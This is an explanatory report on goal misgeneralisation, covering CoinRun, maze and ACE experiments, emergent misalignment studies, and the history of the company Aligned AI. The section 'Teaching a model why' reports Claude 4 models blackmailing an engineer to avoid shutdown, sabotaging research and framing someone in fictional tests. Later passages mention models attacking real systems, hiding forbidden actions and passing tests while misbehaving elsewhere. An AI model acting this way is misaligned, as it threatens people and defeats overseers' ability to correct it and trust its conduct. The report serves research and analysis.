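### The CoinRun test

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and lava, and earns a reward only for getting a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so going to that end earns the same reward as trying to get the coin. In testing, the coin is in a random place. Langosco and colleagues found that agents usually ran past it to the end of the level.

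Armstrong and colleagues repeated the test in 2023. They trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, then tried it on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins. Their other agent used ACE, the company's method for learning several readings of the same labels, as follows:

1. The agent trained on ordinary levels and recorded which situations earned a reward. Each record combined the last two images of the game with the action taken.
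2. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps. It received no rewards there.
3. ACE compared the new images with the old records and produced two possible reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each and chose the coin. This choice supplied one bit of information.
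5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, using the chosen reward function in place of real rewards.

A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two reward functions. For comparison, the researchers ran a policy that learned nothing and switched at random between three ways of moving right.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Margin over the simple policy |
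|---|---|---|
| Simple rightward policy | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, average of two reward functions | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, one bit of human feedback | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The simple policy scores so well because many coins lie on the way to the right. The prudent agent's result is encouraging because nobody told it which goal was correct. Its two goals were easier to combine than those in the earlier example with people and videos.

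### Did ACE solve the problem?

The paper's full title claims to solve goal misgeneralisation, and the text reports a "more than four-fold improvement" over the standard agent. That figure is the ratio of the two agents' values in the last column of the table (16.20 / 3.63, or about 4.5). The ACE agent got about 21% more coins than the standard agent.

Subtracting the simple policy's score makes sense because coins picked up by accident are no evidence of a goal. But Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest that the standard agent's 3.63 points may come entirely from surviving longer. If so, the standard agent had no tendency to seek the coin, and a ratio based on its margin doesn't measure how much better ACE pursued the intended goal. The plain difference of 12.57 points is easier to interpret.

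Even that difference may have more than one cause, since the ACE agents had extra training in the test environment and the standard agent did not. The extra training was short compared with the original 200 million steps, but the researchers didn't test an agent that had the same extra training with "go right" as its reward. They also didn't report how an agent would score if it trained on randomly placed coins with real rewards. Without that score, it is hard to know how often the ACE agent missed the coin because it was pursuing the wrong goal and how often because it died on the way. It missed the coin in 28.3% of the 50,000 levels.

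The best evidence that ACE changed the agent's goal comes from individual levels. In one, the standard agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent goes back for the coin behind it. In another, the standard agent stays at the left, apparently because of the monsters ahead, while the ACE agent goes straight to the coin and wins before the monsters arrive.

In 2023 the algorithm was proprietary, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment from the paper. The scores also can't be compared with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline, though one of them told Armstrong's team that the team's scoring was reasonable.

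The experiment therefore succeeded, but only on one game with two clearly different goals. Armstrong and colleagues are more modest in their closing remarks than in their title, calling generalisation in one test environment "a good start". Their method also required exploring the new levels before anyone had settled the goal. This is harmless in a video game, but might not be for an agent that can do damage while exploring.

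### Training on the exceptions

CoinRun has a much simpler fix if the designers know that the coin might move. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere. Small changes to training don't always work, though. In the maze, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

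Designers may not know which exceptions to include. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to find them automatically. Suppose cheese is worth 1 point and is outside the usual corner in 1% of training mazes. An agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average, so ordinary training may stop with this agent if it only has to get within 0.02 points of the best possible average. In a new setting where the cheese is usually elsewhere, the same agent could lose nearly all the available points.

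Their alternative adds an adversary that chooses the mazes with the highest regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible one. The corner-running agent has a regret of up to 1 when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps presenting those mazes until the agent learns to follow the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of the lowest possible will also score within 0.02 of the best possible in any new mixture of the available mazes. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal.

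The proof assumes that the designers can generate the exceptional mazes and that the reward is correct in them. ACE, by contrast, is for cases where nobody has supplied rewards for the exceptions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest future work on methods that treat the goal as uncertain in those cases.

Researchers have also tried to predict which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Most trained on one object and then another. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with pairs of objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

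The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs they held back. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result, so designers can't assume that agents will always favour the same kind of feature.

Agents also kept earlier goals after training on new ones. If both goals were red, for example, the agent valued redness more and learned less about the second object's shape, so reversing the order of training could change what it pursued. Brown and Young built a model with only a few variables that predicted the agents' preferences well, even for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. Designers could use such a model to predict how an agent will extend its goals before they deploy it, although someone would still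 have to recognise a bad extension as bad.

### Do language models already know what people want?

The CoinRun agent learned only from rewards, and nobody could tell it in words to collect the coin. Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, so they may already contain many of the concepts, connotations and normative assumptions that Armstrong set out to find in his 2019 agenda.

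In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that OpenAI's GPT-4 should make people more optimistic about AI risk. GPT-4 usually did what its users meant and gave sensible answers to ethical questions. Earlier writers had worried that machines would carry out badly stated goals literally. In a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. Nate Soares used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room after Mickey tells it to fill a cauldron.

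Barnett separated the problem of specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person from the problem of making an AI care about that function. He thought GPT-4 showed good progress on the first problem, because people could soon ask such a model whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as the function. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

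According to Barnett, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values and had considered the second problem the hard one. Barnett answered by citing talks and papers in which they had presented both problems as hard. Much of the discussion became a dispute about what people had believed years before. Barnett later regretted some careless wording and restated the main point more simply, saying that language models usually follow instructions as intended rather than taking them to a destructive extreme.

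The evidence favours Barnett on that point, and it weakens the case for extracting everyday preferences by hand. A designer can now ask a language model what "natural" suggests to most people, or whether someone who bought the wrong train ticket wanted to go to the destination on it, and get a good answer.

But Barnett's standard is the judgement of an ordinary person, which doesn't cover Armstrong's hardest cases, such as the race engineered to want slavery. A model may answer fluently in such cases even though people have no settled view for it to learn. And if a powerful AI maximised a model's answers, Goodhart's law would still apply. Participants also confused the debate by using "human values" in two senses. Some meant what people say they value, which a model can learn from text, while others meant what people would value after ideal reflection, which nobody has written down.

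Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", but was still very worried about the alignment of later models. Hubinger thought it would be a close call to choose between what the model Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical human would want, but would probably pick Claude.

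### Narrow training with broad effects

A language model can know what people value and still not act on it, and a small amount of further training can cause this. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave on unrelated tasks. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduces the effect with risky financial data and the model Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers then tried to make the retrained model more honest by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. They had taken this pattern from the original, well-behaved model. The table gives the results for two versions of the technique:

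| Model | Misaligned answers | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 56.3% |
| After training on risky financial data | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| Retrained, with honesty added (first version) | 24.2% | 79.4% |
| Retrained, with honesty added (second version) | 20.8% | 74.6% |

The old pattern still made the retrained model more honest, so the harmful training had apparently left the model's internal representation of honesty in place. This supports the institute's side of the 2023 debate, because the model's behaviour changed far more than its grasp of the concept. Even with the pattern applied, however, at least a fifth of the answers remained misaligned.

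Emergent misalignment also resembles the problem with the coin. Every example of bad financial advice fits both the narrow rule "give bad financial advice" and the broad rule "give harmful answers", so the examples don't determine which rule the model should learn. A developer who wanted only the narrow behaviour would get a model that had partly learned the broad one.

The misalignment spreads unevenly, and researchers can partly predict where. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal response to a test question before the harmful training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that had learned the narrow task equally well without the broader damage, but found no clear example.

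### Teaching a model why

If bad behaviour can spread beyond the training examples, good behaviour might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after the company's Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. For example, a model that found out an engineer was about to shut it down might threaten to reveal the engineer's affair.

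The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 of these, but they had little effect. They then produced new responses to such dilemmas, in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values. Finally, they tried a different kind of example, in which a person faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

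| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the tests, and the model trained on the advice also did better in a broader automated assessment. Training on test-like dilemmas improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues considered this risky, because a model could then pass the test while remaining just as likely to misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in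 the tests, yet misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The title suggests the reasons made the difference, but the quality of the answers also mattered. To write the advice, a model drafted a response and then revised it to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that revision, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. The unrevised answers were also advice about ethical dilemmas, so the format alone can't explain the improvement.

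Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the documents looked nothing like the tests. The researchers tried stories partly because Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a scenario gave the AI a different name. Its good behaviour seemed partly tied to the character "Claude", which is narrower than its developers wanted.

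In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about how they should behave, then put them through identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values, depending on the documents. This is close to concept extrapolation, except that the designers chose between the possible extensions in advance, in ordinary language.

### Evidence that good behaviour doesn't always spread

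Documents don't always have this effect. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment with three copies of a model about the size of its o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well, another on the same number about AIs choosing badly, and the third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

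On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. In ordinary conversations, the first two behaved about equally well on most tests. Both did at least as well as the third, and on one test the model that had read about bad AIs did better than the one that had read about good ones. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggested that reading about alignment of either kind might make the subject more prominent to a model, but it had no firm explanation.

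The two companies' experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. Anthropic's documents explained a particular set of principles and the reasons behind them, and its later reinforcement learning included training against harmful behaviour. OpenAI used fictional scenarios and left out safety training to isolate the scenarios' effect. The comparison suggests that the content of the documents and the later training both matter, but nobody has varied these one at a time across the two set-ups.

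*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more hopeful evidence. In this study, AI agents invented training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, the agents could measure their progress because each problem already had a public test, and no such test exists for a concept that has only just become ambiguous.

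Anthropic's assessment at the end of 2026 was less optimistic than its May results might suggest. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had shown that some kinds of training generalise much better than others, but had not claimed to know in advance which ones would. They also acknowledged that their tests could have missed situations in which Claude would still cause harm.

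Lindsey's team, which studies the internal workings of models, had turned towards finding the causes of bad behaviour and predicting how training will affect it. By then, models had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers who read only a model's words may not learn what goal it is pursuing.

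## The company Aligned AI

Aligned AI, which developed ACE and ran the CoinRun experiment, grew out of a talk on the 2017 impossibility proof. Gorman was living in San Francisco when she met Armstrong, who was giving the talk, according to *Meet Rebecca Gorman*, a short profile by Lev-Ram (2023) for the business magazine Fortune. They began researching together and eventually founded the company to develop and distribute methods for aligning AI with human values. Gorman became chief executive and Armstrong chief technology officer, though Filan introduced him in 2022 as the company's "head boffin".

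They launched the company in Oxford in February 2022. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Aligned AI* calls it a benefit corporation, which in the United States is a company legally set up to benefit the public as well as make a profit. UK law had no such category. *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED*, on the official Companies House register, lists it as an ordinary private limited company, incorporated on 13 December 2021 in Thame, near Oxford. Any duty to put safety ahead of profit would therefore have to come from the company's own rules.

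### Why they chose a company

In March 2022 the founders spent four days answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader asked why they had not set up a charity. Gorman replied that she used to ask Armstrong how alignment research would get into the AI systems people were building. He would say that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar companies would build it in, and she would ask, "But what about everybody else?" They started the company to get alignment research into those other developers' systems. Gorman also wanted to attract talented people who would otherwise take well-paid jobs so they could donate much of their income.

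Aligned AI planned to start by selling "alignment as a service" for the limited AI systems of the time. If enough businesses bought it, the methods would be in wide use before anyone built an AI with general human-level abilities. The founders thought businesses would want algorithms that didn't misbehave when conditions changed and that asked for guidance when something was ambiguous.

The same reader wondered whether anyone would pay for this unless governments required it. Gorman compared the planned product to the design software that engineers use for bridges and skyscrapers. She said engineers would want such software even without regulations, because they don't want their bridges to collapse, and companies would similarly want to avoid the bad publicity and legal settlements that follow when an AI goes wrong. She said the company would begin with research, just as one would work out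 the engineering principles before writing the design software.

In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, Armstrong estimated that solving 10% of AI safety with the company's approach would bring more than 10% of the overall progress, because better extrapolation would also make other safety methods easier. But he warned that if AI capabilities increased quickly, someone might build a superintelligence before the company's work was ready.

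### What readers doubted

The post announcing the company argued that extending values to new situations was nearly sufficient for alignment, and some readers wanted to know what had changed. One reader who had followed Armstrong's work for years downvoted the post because it didn't explain why Armstrong now thought the problem was solvable. This reader would have been happy with a more modest announcement that Armstrong had some good ideas and a reason to turn them into a business.

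Armstrong said he was confident because the problem seemed central to alignment, so a single error was unlikely to make progress on it worthless, and because he and his colleagues had already come up with some of the key concepts. These are reasons to work on the problem, but neither points to a new discovery that made it solvable.

Another reader thought the idea sounded like coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's older proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, were smarter and had more self-control. Armstrong replied that Yudkowsky's method extrapolates the person and then identifies the resulting values, whereas his own extends concepts from one model of the world to another. He had criticised the older proposal because idealising a person could go badly wrong.

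A third reader guessed that the company might train several models on the same data, treat disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar conditions, and then ask a person for help. The company later did something quite close to this with classifiers. The reader thought the approach was promising but was slightly worried that customers' immediate problems would distract the company from the problems specific to very capable AI.

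Armstrong also had to explain how anyone would know the problem was solved. He compared this to asking NASA in 1968 how it knew it could land on the moon. NASA could point to the related problems it had solved, its knowledge of physics and its plans for likely emergencies. For value extrapolation, he wanted the method to succeed in every situation that people could fully test, such as an AI running a school from a list of moral principles, and to survive attempts to break it. He also wanted a much better theory, and inspections of the AI's internal workings that found what researchers expected.

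The reader who had raised the question said that the field was already aiming for most of these things, and doubted that anyone could predict an AI's behavior across such a wide range of cases. Armstrong agreed that the list was not very novel. The company's published experiments, on classifiers and one video game, are much narrower than the school.

In the March discussion, another reader imagined people training an AI only in rooms that contain a chessboard. Outside those rooms, the AI would meet far more than its trainers could review, and would form concepts they didn't understand. Armstrong answered that an AI that knew that human value was fragile would be much more cautious. The reader then asked how long such an AI should wait before acting, since there could always be another value it had missed.

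Armstrong answered practical questions more briefly. When someone asked what it would cost to align a language model with 20 billion parameters, he suggested contacting Gorman on LinkedIn. Another reader asked who had funded the company and how much they had given, and Armstrong replied only that it was based in the UK and that Gorman was the other founder.

### Would selling safety speed up AI?

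The founders had said they would sell a method only if they could do so "responsibly", by which they meant without giving AI capabilities a disproportionate boost. This is a difficult promise to keep for a company that sells reliability. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, reported Gorman's hope that a robot trained in a simulator to pick up one cup could handle cups of other shapes and sizes without retraining. That robot might be safer around people, but it would also be useful in many more places.

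The company emphasised this second benefit in its marketing. A press release titled *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI* (agentic AI is AI that acts on its own) described the company as enabling "the next step change in AI". By Armstrong's reasoning, faster progress in capabilities would leave less time to finish the safety work. ACE probably hasn't sped up the field much, since its published tests used fairly small models and a simple video game.

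### Products and a patent application

Several readers advised the founders to offer help with better-known problems, such as bias and privacy, alongside alignment. They argued that companies would find it easier to buy an extra service from a supplier they already used. The founders agreed, and some of the company's later products addressed bias.

Aligned AI says it developed an algorithm, EquitAI, that makes language models produce text without gender bias, and another, faAIr, that measures and ranks the gender bias of different models. It also reported that the two algorithms won it a CogX prize in September 2023 for the best innovation in reducing algorithmic bias. In 2022 the company released an open-source tool that uses a second language model to screen prompts for misuse, and *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) develops this approach further.

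These tools start with a concept their designers have chosen, such as gender bias, whereas ACE is for cases where the concept is in doubt. Gorman suggested using ACE in robotics and in moderating online forums, and Kahn wrote that it had done very well on a test for detecting toxic language. Gorman also told Kahn that a patent on ACE was pending, and the 2025 paper on ACE still described ACE as patent-pending.

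The company's research was broader than its products. *What is everyone working on in AI alignment?*, a guide to research groups, lists publications by the company on changing preferences, learning values, detecting unfamiliar data and AI governance, as well as concept extrapolation.

### Fortune's coverage in 2023

Fortune published at least two articles on the company in 2023. In an August profile, Lev-Ram wrote that Gorman and her team were "building out an alternative to OpenAI". Gorman told the magazine they had "more inbound sales inquiries than we can service". The profile included no customer names or sales figures. It was part of a series on founders Fortune's editors had chosen to attend the magazine's technology conference.

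In a more detailed article in September, Kahn reported that the company had recently raised $730,000 from angel investors at a valuation of $24 million, but did not say where these figures came from. At that valuation, the investors would have received about 3% of the company. The money might pay a small team for a year or so, but it would do little to help the company compete with OpenAI.

Kahn's headline made clear that the word "breakthrough" came from the company, and he added that the result still had to hold up in real-world testing. Aligned AI went further in its press release, claiming to be the first to "surpass" the CoinRun benchmark. CoinRun has no pass mark, and the company had compared ACE only with its own baselines.

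Kahn's article differed from the company's paper in some details. He described the standard agent, one of these baselines, as the previous best AI software. He also wrote that ACE tests which of its two hypotheses about the goal better fits the new data, but in the experiment a person made that choice for the agent whose score he reported. Readers could easily have concluded that the AI had worked out the right goal by itself.

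Kahn began with a more serious example, the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk. ACE had needed 50 examples to learn about the coin. Armstrong said ACE made good progress with half as many, and that the company wanted it to find the right objective the first time it encountered something unfamiliar. Kahn pointed out that only that ability would have saved the woman.

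### The company since 2023

In May 2024, Companies House listed Aligned AI Limited as active. The company had filed accounts for 2022, and its accounts for 2023 were due that September. The register described its business as software publishing and development.

In early 2025, founders Armstrong and Gorman published *Go home GPT-4o, you're drunk*, a post that explains emergent misalignment as a loss of inhibitions. The ACE paper followed in September. There seems to be no news from 2026 about the company's staff, products, funding or customers, so it is unclear whether it still sells anything. It is also unclear whether the patent application succeeded. The only evidence of strong demand is Gorman's remark from 2023.

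### From one person's values to one ambiguous label

The company began with a much smaller problem than the 2019 agenda, which was meant to define everything that one person wants. *What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?* describes a two-step plan in which an AI would keep every extension of its reward that fits the training and then choose a safe one. The company started on the first step, using ambiguously labelled pictures of lions and huskies.

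Commercial pressure can't fully explain the change, because Armstrong introduced model splintering in 2020, more than a year before the company existed. But a company needs something it can build, test and show to customers, and a classifier suits these needs far better than a theory of meta-preferences. When the founders advertised for staff in 2022, they wanted people who could quickly turn a theory into a working model and test it.

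Armstrong told readers in March 2022 that value extrapolation included almost all his previous ideas. Asked whose values the company would extrapolate, he said it aimed to find a solution acceptable to one given person and then generalise. He now described the goal as having an AI construct "reasonable extensions of human values", rather than aligning it to people's actual but idealised values.

Psychology became less prominent, however. One reader mentioned experiments on mice in which liking something, wanting it and learning about it were partly separate processes, and worried that alignment research had no way to incorporate such findings. They matter for the 2019 agenda because it needs a definition of what counts as a preference. Armstrong hoped that an AI could learn these subtleties from observations or published papers, so that nobody would have to build them in by hand. Developing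 an algorithm that separates lions from deserts doesn't test whether an AI can do this.

The company also made the research harder for outsiders to check. Armstrong had developed the agenda in public, where readers could point out mistakes in half-finished ideas, but the company kept its algorithm private through the HappyFaces and CoinRun tests. Full details appeared only in 2025, three years after those of DivDis and D-BAT.

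During those years, other researchers found weaknesses in DivDis and D-BAT, but they couldn't run the same tests on ACE. The patent application doesn't fully explain the delay, because patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, and inventors can publish their work as soon as they file. Anyone can study the method now that it is public, but if a patent is granted, developers could still need the company's permission to use it. That might bring in revenue, but could also put off some of the smaller developers Gorman had wanted to reach.
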